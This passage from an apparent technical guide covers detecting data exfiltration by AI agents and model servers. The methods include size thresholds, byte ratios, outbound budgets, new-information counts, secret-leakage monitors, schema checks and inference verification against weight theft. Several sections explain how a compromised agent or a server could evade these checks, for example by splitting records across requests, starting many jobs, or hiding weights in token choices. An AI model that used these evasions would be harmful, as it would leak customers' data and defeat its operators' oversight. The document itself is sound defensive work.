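If the sizes of harmless ticket updates followed a bell curve, the 1,160-byte cut-off, which is three standard deviations above the mean, would flag about three of them a day. But language-model traffic often has a long upper tail, and not only in coding sessions. *ServeGen* (2025) found that a mixture of two long-tailed distributions, Pareto and lognormal, best fitted the input lengths of general-purpose requests to language models. *Denoising Surface* (2026) reports on two collections of chat prompts that have the same median length, 42 tokens, but means of 99.8 and 207.7. A minority of very long prompts accounts for the difference. Both findings are about prompts rather than tool requests, but the sizes of ticket comments that quote customers' messages could easily show some of the same tail.

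Using a high quantile as the threshold requires no assumption about the shape of the size distribution. The 99.9th percentile, for example, is the size that only one request in a thousand exceeded during training. If the traffic stays the same, this threshold will flag about two of the support agent's 2,000 updates a day.

Another option is a robust score, one that a few extreme values can't distort. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, recommend this one, with an alert above 3.5:

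score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. The constant makes the score match a count of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate the advantage with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and the others 8.2 and 8.3. The two large values inflate the standard deviation so much that they lie less than two standard deviations from the mean, but their robust scores are about 26. No value in a sample of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the sample's mean. An operator who applies the three-deviation rule to a small set of training requests may therefore miss every leak, however large.

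A robust score computed on the raw sizes still treats a natural long tail as outliers. Seo (2006), in *A Review and Comparison of Methods for Detecting Outliers in Univariate Data Sets*, simulated lognormal data and found that median-based rules flagged more values as the data became more skewed. Taking the logarithm of each size before computing the median and the MAD corrects this.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the ticket updates keep their mean and standard deviation but follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of their sizes form a bell curve. The median is then about 595 bytes. On the logarithmic scale, the 1,100-byte body scores 2.2 and passes, while the 9,800-byte body scores 9.8. The rules compare as follows:

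| Rule | Cut-off | Harmless updates flagged | Extra customer records that fit in an average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 1,160 bytes | 19 a day | 5 |
| Robust score on the size | 1,180 bytes | 16 a day | 5 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1,430 bytes | 2 a day | 8 |
| Robust score on the logarithm | 1,610 bytes | 1 every two days | 9 |
| Chebyshev score below 0.01 | 2,420 bytes | 1 every three years | 18 |

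These are calculations from an idealised curve, and real traffic would produce more very large requests than the last two rows show. But even a moderate tail raises false alarms under the three-deviation rule from three a day to 19.

Taking logarithms compresses the large values that a detector is looking for, which makes them harder to flag. Seo gives an example with 50 random lognormal values. A cut-off of two standard deviations flagged three large values before the transformation. Afterwards it flagged two small values and none of the large ones. The problem also grows with the spread of the data. For a lognormal distribution with the spread of Claude Code's output in Zhu and colleagues' traces, the logarithmic cut-off would be about 135 times the median, or 34,000 tokens, so a very large leak could go unflagged.

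For a long-tailed endpoint with plenty of traffic, the high quantile is the best of these rules. It flags a predictable share of requests, and a single leak in the training data moves it by only one place in the ranking. Fourteen days of ticket updates leave 28 requests above the 99.9th percentile, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. The delivery-address endpoint, with three requests a day, would take eleven months to produce one. For that endpoint, the robust score on the logarithm is more practical because a few dozen requests are enough for a rough median and MAD. A quantile also treats a body of 1,500 bytes and one of 30,620 bytes alike, so the detector should also calculate a score to rank the alerts.

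### Comparing bytes sent with bytes received

The size of the reply can show whether a request is mainly fetching or sending data. Bullard and Gerth (2014), in *PCR*, a conference presentation, propose the producer/consumer ratio for this purpose:

ratio = (bytes sent − bytes received) / (bytes sent + bytes received)

The producer-consumer ratio runs from −1, when a program only receives data, to 1, when it only sends data. Bullard and Gerth give typical values of −0.5 for web browsing, 0.4 for sending email and 1 for a file upload. They count only application data, not packet headers or retransmissions.

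The ratio is the number of bytes sent minus the number received, divided by their total. A support agent's ticket update that sends 620 bytes and receives 210 has a ratio of 0.49. An order lookup by the same agent that sends 80 bytes and receives 4,000 has a ratio of −0.96. If the agent adds 5,000 bytes of customer data to the lookup's search field and the reply stays the same size, the ratio rises to 0.12 because a request meant to fetch data now sends more than it receives.

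In a profile as narrow as this one, the body size alone would reveal the change. The ratio is more useful when sizes vary widely but the main direction of data flow doesn't, as with a tool that fetches documents of any length, or when the operator can see only the byte totals of encrypted traffic. It is a poor measure of a leak's severity, because any request with an empty reply has a ratio of 1, even if it sends only one byte. An attacker who controls the server can also disguise an upload by returning a lot of data. A reply of 120,000 bytes would bring the altered lookup's ratio back to −0.92.

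Like body size, the ratio needs separate profiles. At Bullard's own company, a single harmless Apple background service turned the whole site's daily ratio positive. Calls to a language model would have a similar effect. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a model-hosting platform, with 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens. Measured in tokens, the ratio is 0.87, so ordinary model traffic looks like an upload.

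### Size rules in existing products

Security products already use these measures, but usually apply them to connections or totals instead of single requests. Cisco's *PCR-Based Network Anomaly Detection*, called "Data Leak detection" in earlier versions, applies the producer/consumer ratio to each workload's traffic. Its alerts can appear up to ten minutes after the event, so they help with an investigation but can't stop the request. OPSWAT's guide for analysts, *Data Exfiltration Investigation*, recommends sorting network flows by bytes sent and looking for those with far more bytes sent than received.

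Elastic's *Data Exfiltration Detection* looks for unusually high numbers of bytes sent to an address, port, country or region. Elastic suggests filtering out known programs to reduce false positives. This would be risky with an agent, because the agent itself may cause the most false positives, and filtering it out would also hide its leaks.

Splunk's *Deep dive* describes a rule that adds up the bytes sent between each source and destination in five-minute periods, then looks for outliers, using the hour of the day as one input. These totals hide moderate leaks. If the ticket updates arrive at random around the clock, a five-minute period contains about seven of them, and their total size has a mean of 4,300 bytes and a standard deviation of about 1,700. Ten extra customer records add 1,000 bytes, which is more than five standard deviations for a single update but only 0.6 for the five-minute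 total.

Gateways also enforce fixed limits on the size of a request. They are generous, because their main purpose is to protect servers from overload:

| Product | Documented limit |
|---|---|
| Kong AI Gateway | 256 KB for a body, as an example |
| NeuralTrust | 1 MB for a body, 8 KB for headers, 2 KB for an address |
| agentgateway | 2 MiB for a buffered body, 32 MiB for model calls |

Kong's *Request Size Limiting Policy* gives oversized prompts and denial-of-service attacks as the reasons for its cap. Even a 256 KB request can hold about 2,600 customer records. NeuralTrust's default limits would allow about 10,000 records in a request's body and 50 passwords of 40 characters each in its URL.

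A limit can be much tighter when it applies to a single tool. Kong's *Limit A2A request body size* explains how to set a cap for one AI agent so that the gateway rejects larger requests. A similar cap of a few thousand bytes on the ticket endpoint would block the comment with 300 customer records, but the agent could split the records among smaller updates.

Size limits also affect what other checks can read. According to agentgateway's *Buffering*, a request fails if a policy needs the complete body and the body exceeds the limit. Cloudflare's *All http.request.body.\* fields (except http.request.body.size)* describes rules that, for Enterprise customers, can read only the first 128 KB of a body, though a separate field gives its full size. A rule that searches for customer data would miss anything after the first 128 KB, so a large body deserves an alert even if the readable part looks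 harmless.

### How informative size is for each kind of request

Size is most informative for tool calls with a fixed schema, such as an order lookup. The fields are short and predictable, so even a few dozen extra bytes are worth investigating. A common cause of false alarms is a new version of the tool that adds a field. An analyst can recognise this because every request grows by about the same amount, starting when the new version is released. Batch requests also cause false alarms. If the agent closes 50 tickets in one call after an outage, the body is much longer than usual, but each entry has its normal length.

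In free-text fields, such as the ticket comment, request size can reveal bulk leaks but not single passwords. A false alarm usually occurs when a customer sends a long email thread or error log and the agent quotes it. The traffic log doesn't contain the text, but the analyst can use the job number to find the ticket and the customer's original message. The alert is probably harmless if the long passage came from that message, but the passage is a leak if it contains other customers' details. A long incoming message is not enough to dismiss the alert, since an attacker could have written it.

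*FineServe* (2026) reports that the lengths of model outputs had much the same distribution across the tasks in its dataset, mostly below 300 tokens, while input lengths differed strongly. A tool call's arguments are part of the model's output, so one profile of comment lengths may be enough for several types of ticket. Calls to the model, which contain its input, are more likely to need separate profiles.

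Size alone is nearly useless for flagging file uploads. A text file may be a few kilobytes and a scanned contract several megabytes, so the normal range already includes most of what an attacker would want to send. If a customer asks for copies of a year's invoices and the agent uploads them all at once, the upload may trigger an alert. To check it, an analyst would look for the request in the customer's message, then compare the upload with the invoices in the company's storage. The upload should be only slightly larger than the invoices, or about a third larger if the tool uses base64, a common way of writing files as text. A file not mentioned in the task is suspicious at any size.

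Calls to a language model are also hard to judge by total size, because each one usually repeats the conversation so far. Most inputs in Nixon and colleagues' data were between about 100 and 100,000 tokens long. Adding another 300 customer records to one of the support agent's model calls would increase its size by only half a standard deviation. Long conversations and long documents regularly produce much larger increases.

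The growth from one call to the next is easier to predict. Nixon and colleagues had no conversation identifiers, so they linked requests by length. For each request, they looked for earlier requests from the same user with a combined input and output that would fit inside the new input, and chose the one that left the smallest gap. An operator who has job numbers can link the calls directly and calculate the same gap. Suppose one call sends 200,000 bytes, the model replies with 2,000, and a tool then returns 4,000. The next call should send about 206,000 bytes. If it sends 236,000, about 30,000 bytes are unexplained. A document the agent had just read would account for them, and the tool-call log should show when it was read and how long it was.

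## Counting how much new information leaves over time

An agent can stay under a per-request size limit by sending less data in each request. If the support agent spreads the 300 customer records over 60 ticket updates, each update grows by 500 bytes, and an update of average size stays below the 1,160-byte cut-off. To catch this leak, the detector has to keep a running total across requests.

The total number of bytes sent isn't sensitive enough to detect the leak. Even if the number of ticket updates varied only by chance, the daily total of 1.24 million bytes would have a standard deviation of about 29,000 bytes, so adding 30,000 bytes of customer records would raise it by about one standard deviation. If the agent sent the records in place of its usual comments, the total wouldn't change.

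### Web Tap's filters and running totals

*Web Tap* (Borders and Prakash, 2004) combined a daily total with several other checks to find spyware and tunnels, which are programs that hide other communication inside ordinary web requests. It ran on a proxy and recorded the browsing of 30 volunteers for 40 days, a total of 428,608 requests to 6,441 websites. The researchers chose the thresholds using data from the first week.

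| Filter | What raises an alert | Alerts in 40 days | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header format | Headers that a browser wouldn't send | 240 | 0% |
| Delay time | Requests to a site at fixed intervals | 118 | 5% |
| Request size | A single request over 3 KB | 38 | 34% |
| Daily bandwidth | More than 20 KB to one site in a day | 106 | 32% |
| Regularity over 8 hours | Activity spread too evenly | 132 | 11% |
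| Regularity over 48 hours | Activity spread too evenly | 65 | 7% |
| Time of day | Requests when the user is normally inactive | 68 | 28% |

People browse in bursts, whereas a program that leaks data slowly has to keep sending for hours. The regularity filters use this difference. One test raises an alert if a computer contacted a given site in more than 16% of five-minute periods. Another divides the standard deviation of the bytes sent by their mean, which gives a low value for steady traffic. An attacker could defeat the second test with an occasional large request, but the number of active periods would still be high.

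Web Tap's daily total covers only the bytes an attacker could change without triggering the header filter, such as the path in an address or the body of a request. Web Tap also adds two bytes per request to account for information hidden in the timing or similar places. Raising the daily limit from 20 KB to 60 KB reduced the alerts from 106 to 18 and eliminated the false ones, but tripled the amount an attacker could send to a site each day.

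Together the filters raised 767 alerts in 40 days, or about 19 a day, of which 2.3 a day were false. An operator looking only for stolen data would dismiss many more, because Borders and Prakash counted alerts on advertising servers, file uploads and harmless programs on timers as correct detections for some of the filters, and they found no tunnel in the volunteers' traffic. The 40 days included the week they had used to set the thresholds.

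In a test of three existing tunnelling programs, Web Tap flagged Wsh and Firepass immediately because both added unusual headers. Hopster imitated a browser's headers, but it contacted its server so often that the regularity filter caught it after 80 minutes. The delay filter flagged it after two hours, and the daily limit after three.

The researchers also wrote their own tunnel, which copied the format of Internet Explorer's requests and contacted its server once an hour. While the tunnel was idle, the delay filter detected it after 2 hours and 10 minutes and a regularity filter after 6 hours and 40 minutes. When they used it to list a folder and copy a 25 KB document, the size filter detected it immediately. But the tunnel did not split the file, and Borders and Prakash acknowledge that a program given the thresholds could count the bytes it sends and stop just below the limit.

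Most of these filters would help little with an AI agent. An agent is a program, so its harmless requests may have unusual headers, follow a timer or continue all night. The size and bandwidth filters still make sense, but not with Web Tap's limits. A limit of 20 KB a day works for people because they send very little to most websites. The support agent would reach that limit after about 32 ticket updates.

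The detector in *Malicious Overtones* (Powell, 2019) learns each computer's normal pattern instead of assuming a human one. It uses only the number of bytes that the computer exchanges with each outside system over time. It splits this record into cycles of different lengths, from seconds to weeks, and looks for unusual rhythms, bursts or balances between sending and receiving. It flagged fewer than 2% of normal connections. In tests with simulated theft, it worked well on an office workstation but poorly on a web server, because a server's normal traffic looks like exfiltration. An agent that sends long conversations to a language model would probably cause the same problem.

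### Counting only what a request adds

Much of what a computer sends is predictable. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008), Borders and Prakash found that half an hour on a social network produced over 1.3 MB of requests, enough to hold about 195,000 credit card numbers. Nearly all of this data repeated earlier requests or came from the website itself. They therefore predicted each request and counted only its difference from the prediction.

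The prediction uses earlier requests, the server's replies and the rules of the protocol. The method then counts each part of a request as follows:

- **Fixed headers:** These count in full once. After that, only changes count.
- **Cookies:** The server supplies their values, so only departures from those values count.
- **Links:** Choosing one of n links on a page conveys log₂(n) bits. A click on one of 64 links counts as 6 bits, however long the address is.
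- **Forms:** The field names come from the page and cost nothing. A tick box counts as one bit. Text that the user enters counts in full, or as a change from the default text if there is any.
- **Other requests:** The method compares each one with recent requests to the same server and counts the edit distance, which is the size of the list of edits needed to turn one text into the other.

An attacker can't reduce this count by encrypting the data, because encrypted data is just as unpredictable. The method also doesn't need to recognise the data. The count is an upper limit on how much information could have leaked, except through the timing of requests, which the 2008 version ignored.

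Borders and Prakash tried it on six half-hour browsing sessions. The last column shows the results of a version from the following year:

| Session | Raw bytes | New bytes, 2008 | New share, 2008 | New share, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web mail | 619,661 | 37,218 | 6.01% | 0.64% |
| Sports news | 1,187,579 | 49,785 | 4.19% | 1.12% |
| News | 502,208 | 16,582 | 3.30% | 0.65% |
| Shopping | 913,226 | 26,390 | 2.89% | 0.67% |
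| Social network | 1,404,251 | 15,453 | 1.10% | 0.91% |
| Blog | 108,565 | 351 | 0.32% | 0.32% |

The 2008 figures were still too high for most sites because the method found links only in a page's plain HTML. When a script or a Flash advertisement built an address, the method counted that address as information from the user. In the web mail session, the median request contained 5 new bytes, but a few large requests raised the mean to 73. The blog had no links built by scripts, so its figure is close to the best the method can do.

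*Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) continued the work. A patent application from the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (Borders, 2009), describes a version that runs each page's scripts in a simulated browser to find the addresses they produce. It also counts the information in the timing of requests, assigning 6 bits to a request that follows within three seconds of the last one and more after a longer gap.

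Borders tested this version on 30 days of browsing by ten people. The average request was 980 bytes long, of which the method counted 15.8 as new. Gzip, a general compression program, still left an average of 132 bytes even when given all the earlier traffic, because it removes repeated text but doesn't interpret links or scripts. In another test, Borders hid a 100 KB leak in a day's browsing, in short bursts that resembled normal activity. The leak was barely visible in the raw byte count but stood out in the count of new bytes.

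These results may not carry over to traffic with more free text. Borders left out the bodies of web mail requests, where people write the most, to protect the volunteers' privacy. He also expected email to be harder to measure than browsing because most of it is free text.

The support agent's ticket updates have the same problem. In a typical 620-byte body, the method can discount the field names, the punctuation and a ticket number that the service supplied. It can't discount the agent's 553-byte comment, which is newly written, so about 89% of the body counts as new.

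An agent moves data between services, so the proxy should discount only what the same recipient has already sent or received. Borders and Prakash could safely discount the contents of server replies because a browser's user doesn't normally steal data that a website has just sent. But the support agent gets customer records from the reply to an order lookup, and if it pastes them into a ticket, they are new to the ticket service even though they have already passed through the proxy. When customers can read their own tickets, the proxy should treat each customer as a separate recipient, because copying a comment from one customer's ticket to another's can also be a leak.

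### A model call that resends its history

Counting new data helps most when an agent repeats itself. Suppose the support agent uses a separate, smaller model for live chats. The first call in a chat sends 12 kB, which covers the system prompt, the tool definitions and the customer's first message. Each later call resends everything so far and adds 3 kB. Over 40 turns, the calls grow from 12 kB to 129 kB, and their total is:

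40 × 12 + 3 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 480 + 2,340 = 2,820 kB

Only the first 12 kB and the 39 additions of 3 kB are new, which comes to 129 kB, or 4.6% of the total. Even this is an overestimate, because part of each addition is the model's own previous reply, which the provider already has, and the provider will have seen the system prompt in earlier chats.

Suppose that a compromised tool sends 300 customer records to the same endpoint in a separate request, using an attacker's account. Those 30 kB are only 1% of the chat's raw total but 23% of its new data. The raw total also depends heavily on how long the chat lasts. Four more turns would add 546 kB to it, far more than the leak, but only 12 kB of new data.

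The proxy can make this count without keeping the text of the conversation. After each call, it stores the length of the history and a hash of it, computed with a secret key. When the next call arrives, it hashes the same length of text from the start of that call's history. If the two hashes match, only the text after that point is new. Gzip would be a poor substitute because it searches only about the last 32 kB for repeated text, and the chat's calls are longer than that from the eighth turn on.

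Some agents shorten a long conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. The hashes then no longer match, and the whole request counts as new. An edit-distance comparison would discount the unchanged text, but the proxy would need to keep the previous text in memory until the conversation ends. The summary would still count as new because the agent has reworded the older messages.

### Setting an outbound budget

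An outbound budget caps how much an agent may send in a set period. The operator can set it from the same training records as the size test, by counting the new bytes in each period and choosing a limit that harmless work rarely exceeds. For the live chats, a budget of 150 kB of new data would leave some room above the 129 kB of a 40-turn conversation. A budget in raw bytes would have to allow at least 2,820 kB for the same conversation.

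A daily budget would be much less useful for the ticket service. The comments contain about 1.1 million new bytes a day, so the budget would have to be at least that large. An agent that sent customer records in place of all its comments could send 11,000 records a day without exceeding the budget.

A budget for each job is tighter. Suppose a job normally writes one to three ticket updates and almost never sends more than 5,000 new bytes. If a job tries to spread the 300 records over 60 updates, each update contains about 1,053 new bytes. With a budget of 5,000 new bytes per job, the proxy would block the fifth update, after 20 records had left.

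An attacker could get around this by starting 60 jobs, for example by sending 60 messages that each ask for a few records. The operator can add a weekly budget for each recipient, which would catch the leak if all 60 tickets belonged to one customer but miss an attacker with 60 customer accounts. An overall budget for the agent would cover that case, but it would have to be loose enough for all the agent's legitimate work. Borders and Prakash suggest a similar combination for Web Tap, with a separate limit for each site and a total for each user, because a tunnel that contacts several servers would otherwise get a new allowance at each one.

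When an agent reaches its budget, the proxy can block further requests, hold them for approval or slow them down. Blocking is easiest to justify when the budget covers one job, since the agent can continue with its other work. If a daily budget for the whole agent runs out at 3 p.m., blocking makes every customer wait until the budget resets.

### Estimating how much of a secret has leaked

With a byte budget, a password counts the same as a harmless sentence of equal length. Chauhan and Revankar tried to measure how much an agent's replies reveal about the secrets in its context and add this up over a conversation.

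After each reply, Chauhan and Revankar's monitor uses a small trained model to compare the text with the real secrets and with 16 alternatives. The more clearly the reply matches the real secrets, the higher its score. The monitor adds up the scores, edits suspicious parts of a reply when the total reaches 90% of a budget, and blocks the reply at 100%. The score for one reply can't exceed log₂(17), or about 4.09 bits, because the model is choosing among only 17 possibilities. With a 10-bit budget, the monitor therefore needs at least three turns to block anything. An agent could reveal a complete password in one reply without using up the budget, so Chauhan and Revankar rely on other detectors to catch this.

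A test of the monitor used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak a small part of a secret. The monitor detected 90% of the conversations, typically around the ninth turn. Llama Guard, a model that judged each turn separately, detected 12%, and a search for exact copies of the secret detected none. In the conversations the monitor missed, the leaks came near the start and the conversation ended before the total reached the budget.

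Chauhan and Revankar report no false blocks, but this is weak evidence that the monitor would not block harmless conversations, because all 50 test conversations contained attacks. The paper also has a separate set of 1,000 harmless examples, but each is a single prompt, and a single turn can never reach a 10-bit budget.

The estimate is also poorly suited to a strict budget because it is based on a lower limit, so the true leak may be larger. The count of new bytes is an upper limit, so an operator could use it to cap the total and use the leakage score to choose which conversations within that cap to examine. For the support agent, the operator would have to apply the score to tool-call arguments, which the test left out. The totals would also have to carry over between conversations, since an attacker could otherwise reset the budget by starting a new one.

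### Slowing the theft of model weights

Limits on outbound traffic are most effective when the secret is very large. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can take up a terabyte. If the machines that hold them could send only 10 GB a day, copying the weights would take 100 days. The same limit would not protect a password, which fits in a single request.

A company can't impose such a tight limit on the servers that answer its users, because the replies have to get out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls one of these servers and hides the model's weights in its replies. Where "soon" and "quickly" would fit equally well, for example, the server could choose "soon" to send a 0 and "quickly" to send a 1. The text would still read naturally, so a filter that looks for strange text would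 miss the hidden data.

One defence runs the same prompt through the same model on a trusted machine. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, the trusted machine should choose the same tokens, but small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the result when two tokens are almost tied. The verifier therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token, and flags those that rounding is unlikely to explain. An attacker can then leak data only through token choices that could pass as rounding errors. Like the edit distance, this method limits the leak to what can't be predicted from an honest process.

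Checking a reply is faster than writing it, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Rinberg and colleagues report that processing them this way is typically three to ten times faster.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's detector reduced the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a 1 TB model on a service that sends about a terabyte a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, the company may have found the intruder or replaced the model with a better one. But 0.5% of that traffic is still 5 GB a day, enough for 50 million of the support agent's customer records. The paper also reports its false positive rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions.

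Inference verification wouldn't detect leaks from prompt injection, because it checks whether the server ran the model correctly. If a hidden instruction causes the support agent's model to put a password in a ticket comment, the server has still done this, and the trusted machine will produce the same comment from the same prompt.

A patient attacker can also limit the number of suspicious tokens in each reply. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence across replies without letting the risk of a false alarm grow over time. But honest servers produce mismatches too. Across the four models they tested, 41% to 87% of harmless replies contained at least one. Their monitor therefore also accounts for how nearly tied the candidate tokens were, since rounding is a less plausible explanation when one token was clearly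 ahead.

The same calculation would work for ticket updates. Suppose at most 20% of harmless updates exceed 800 bytes. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2.6 after each update over 800 bytes and by 0.6 after each shorter one. On harmless traffic, the average multiplier is at most 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that harmless traffic ever brings the score to 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If the agent adds five customer records to every update, nearly all the updates will exceed 800 bytes, and six in a row would raise the score from 1 to about 309.

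Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use earlier replies to choose the multipliers and leave the score unchanged unless suspicious replies have been more common than normal. They also allow for the chance that they have underestimated the normal rate, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software resemble those they used for calibration.

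In their tests, the monitor detected every simulated attack by a server that didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. For comparison, they also tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token classed as "dangerous" under Rinberg and colleagues' categories. That rule missed all of these attacks and flagged every harmless series of replies. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine results over time, so the comparison is evidence against a single-token alarm more than against their detector.

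An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because the server can then limit the hidden data to places where two tokens are nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every such attack that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which produces more mismatches even without an attack, the monitor detected none within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times the output of the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied. A 40-character password would take about 10,500 tokens, or fewer than 40 replies of the average length in the test.

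## Flagging requests by structure

Size tests and outbound budgets measure only how much data requests contain. A structure test checks a request's fields and the characters in them, so it can catch leaks too small to noticeably change the request's size, such as a password in the status field.

An operator can take the expected structure from a published schema or learn it from past requests.

### Checking requests against a declared schema

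Agents call tools in two main ways, through function calls and through the Model Context Protocol. In a function call, the model writes a structured object, usually in JSON, that names the function and its arguments (*TraceAegis*, 2025). Under the protocol, a tool server gives the agent a list of its tools that describes each one and specifies its input in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing JSON data (*VIPER-MCP*, 2026). OpenAPI, a common format for documenting web services, describes request bodies in much the same way.

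A schema for the ticket updates might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "ticket_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5,7}$" },
    "status": { "enum": ["open", "in_progress", "resolved", "on_hold"] },
    "comment": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 4000 }
  },
  "required": ["ticket_id", "status", "comment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A proxy that enforces this schema rejects a ticket number containing letters, a status outside the list, a comment longer than 4,000 characters and any field the schema doesn't name. The last line is needed to reject unnamed fields, which JSON Schema allows by default, so an operator who starts from a published schema may have to add it.

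The structure check has to happen before the request leaves the agent. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) lists schema compliance as one of MCP's built-in security properties because it reduces the risk of malformed input. This protects the server but not the agent's data, because a server that rejects a request for containing an extra field has already received that field.

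The server also writes the schema, so a malicious tool could declare an optional "context" field with instructions to fill it with the conversation so far. A request that leaked the whole conversation would then fit the schema. *VIPER-MCP* notes that tool descriptions guide the model's choice of arguments, and that the protocol doesn't enforce consistency between what a tool advertises and what it does. The operator should therefore review each schema once, save a copy and check requests against that copy. If the server later declares a different schema, someone should review the change before the proxy allows it.

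The proxy should check the request body as the agent sent it, because many JSON parsers keep only the last of two fields with the same name. If the body contains two "comment" fields and the proxy checks only the parsed version, it forwards the first one unchecked.

### Learning the structure from past requests

Some endpoints have no published schema. Even when one exists, it describes what the service accepts, which is often much more than the agent uses. For example, an email tool may allow a "bcc" field for hidden recipients, even if a support agent has never used it. If the agent suddenly fills in that field, the request deserves an alert, although it is valid under the schema.

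Kruegel and Vigna's web-attack detector learns the usual structure of requests from examples. Besides the length score, it has five models, which it trains on the first 1,000 requests to each program on a website. Two of them apply to the request as a whole. The first records every set of fields that appeared together during training and flags any other set. The second records pairs of fields that always appeared in the same order and flags a request that reverses a pair.

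The remaining three detectors check the value of one field at a time. The simplest tests whether a field takes its values from a fixed list. It keeps a counter that rises by one when a value is new and falls by one when the value has appeared before. For the ticket status, the counter rises a few times and then falls with almost every request. The counter is therefore negatively correlated with the number of requests so far, so the detector saves the values it has seen and flags any others. If the correlation is positive, it treats the field as unrestricted.

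This rule can fail badly on ticket numbers. If the average ticket receives more than two updates, more than half of the ticket numbers in the training data are repeats and the counter falls. The detector would then treat the numbers as a fixed list and flag every new ticket. The support agent normally writes one to three updates per job, which is close to this limit. Declaring the field's format in a schema avoids the problem.

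Another model infers a grammar, a set of rules that can produce all the training values. It starts with a network of states that reproduces exactly those values, with a separate path for each one, then merges states step by step. A thousand five-digit ticket numbers might shrink to a short chain that allows any digit in each of five positions. The method chooses merges that raise the probability of the model given the data:

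p(model | data) ∝ p(data | model) × p(model)

The first factor on the right is higher for networks that fit the training values closely, and the second is higher for small networks. In a network with N states, every transition and every possible output character divides p(model) by N + 1. Merging stops when the product no longer rises. The probabilities of all possible values sum to 1, so even common values have low probabilities. The detector therefore tests only whether the network can produce a new value.

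Building the grammar is practical for short fields but takes much more computation for long ones. Kruegel and colleagues report that the number of steps in the simple version grows with the cube of the total length of the training values. For 1,000 ticket comments of 553 characters, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ steps. In their optimised version, the number of steps grows with the number of values times the square of their length, which is about 300 million for the same comments.

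### The character distribution test

The last model counts how often each character occurs in a value, sorts the counts from highest to lowest and adds them up in six bins. The first bin holds the most common character, the second holds the next three, and so on. The test ignores which character is in which place. To see what it measures, take this ticket comment:

The customer was charged twice for the same order on Monday. I checked the payment record, found the duplicate and refunded it. The money should reach the account within five working days. I have told the customer by email and asked them to reply if it does not arrive.

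It has 269 characters, including 48 spaces and 30 instances of the letter "e". Base64 text uses an alphabet of 64 characters. If the data is encrypted or compressed first, all 64 are about equally likely. The table compares the comment with a perfectly even spread:

| Rank of the character | Share in the comment | Share in an even spread over 64 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 1.6% |
| 2–4 | 23.8% | 4.7% |
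| 5–7 | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| 8–12 | 20.8% | 7.8% |
| 13–16 | 9.3% | 6.3% |
| 17–256 | 11.5% | 75.0% |

A real random string of this length is less even, because some characters occur more often by chance and the sorting moves them to the front. About 60% of its characters would fall in the last bin, still five times the share in the comment.

The detector uses a chi-squared test to turn the difference into a probability. For each bin, it calculates (observed − expected)² / expected, where the expected count comes from the average of the training values, and then adds up the results. With six bins, a total above 20.5 has a probability of less than 0.1%. If the expected counts came from the comment above, a random string of the same length would score roughly 600.

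The test is much weaker when the secret is a small part of the text. If a random 40-character password replaces part of a comment of average length, the share in the last bin rises from about 12% to 16%. This gives a chi-squared total of about 12, and a total at least that high would occur by chance around 4% of the time. An order number, a tracking code and a phone number in the same comment would have a similar effect.

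Sorting the counts also means that they stay the same if an attacker shifts every character by a fixed amount. Kruegel and Vigna present this as a strength, since the shift can't hide malicious code. It is a drawback for detecting exfiltration, because customer records written in ordinary English also score the same after the shift. This disguise would hide the records from a search for known names without making them any more likely to fail the character test.

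### Combining the models in three ticket requests

Each model returns a probability p, where a value near 0 means that the request is unusual in that respect. The detector combines them in a weighted sum:

score = sum of weight × (1 − p)

The detector calculates one score for which fields a request contains and their order, and a separate score for each field's value. Kruegel and colleagues set all the weights in these scores to 1 in their experiments. The detector raises an alert if any score exceeds its threshold, which by default is 10% above the highest score in the training data.

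The first example is a ticket update with an extra field called "attachment". The strict schema rejects it. The learned models flag it too, because this set of fields never appeared in training. If all the training requests had the same three fields, each of them scored 0, and the new set adds 1 to the score. The test would be less clear on an endpoint with many optional fields. Ten optional fields allow 1,024 combinations, so a harmless request may easily contain one that never appeared in training.

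In the second example, the agent sets the status to "on_hold" for the first time. The schema allows this value, but the learned list doesn't contain it. The longest status in training was "in_progress", with 11 characters. The field has a mean length of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, so the length of "in_progress" adds 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56, to its score. If the character test adds nothing, the threshold is about 0.61. The unfamiliar value "on_hold" adds 1, so the detector raises a false alert. An operator with a complete schema should use its declared list instead of the learned one. Either list would catch a password sent as the status.

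The third request's comment is an encoded string of average length. The schema allows it because the comment can be any text. The character test gives it a probability of almost 0, which adds 1 to the score. The length adds nothing, and neither does the grammar if it has become general enough to allow any text, so the total is 1.

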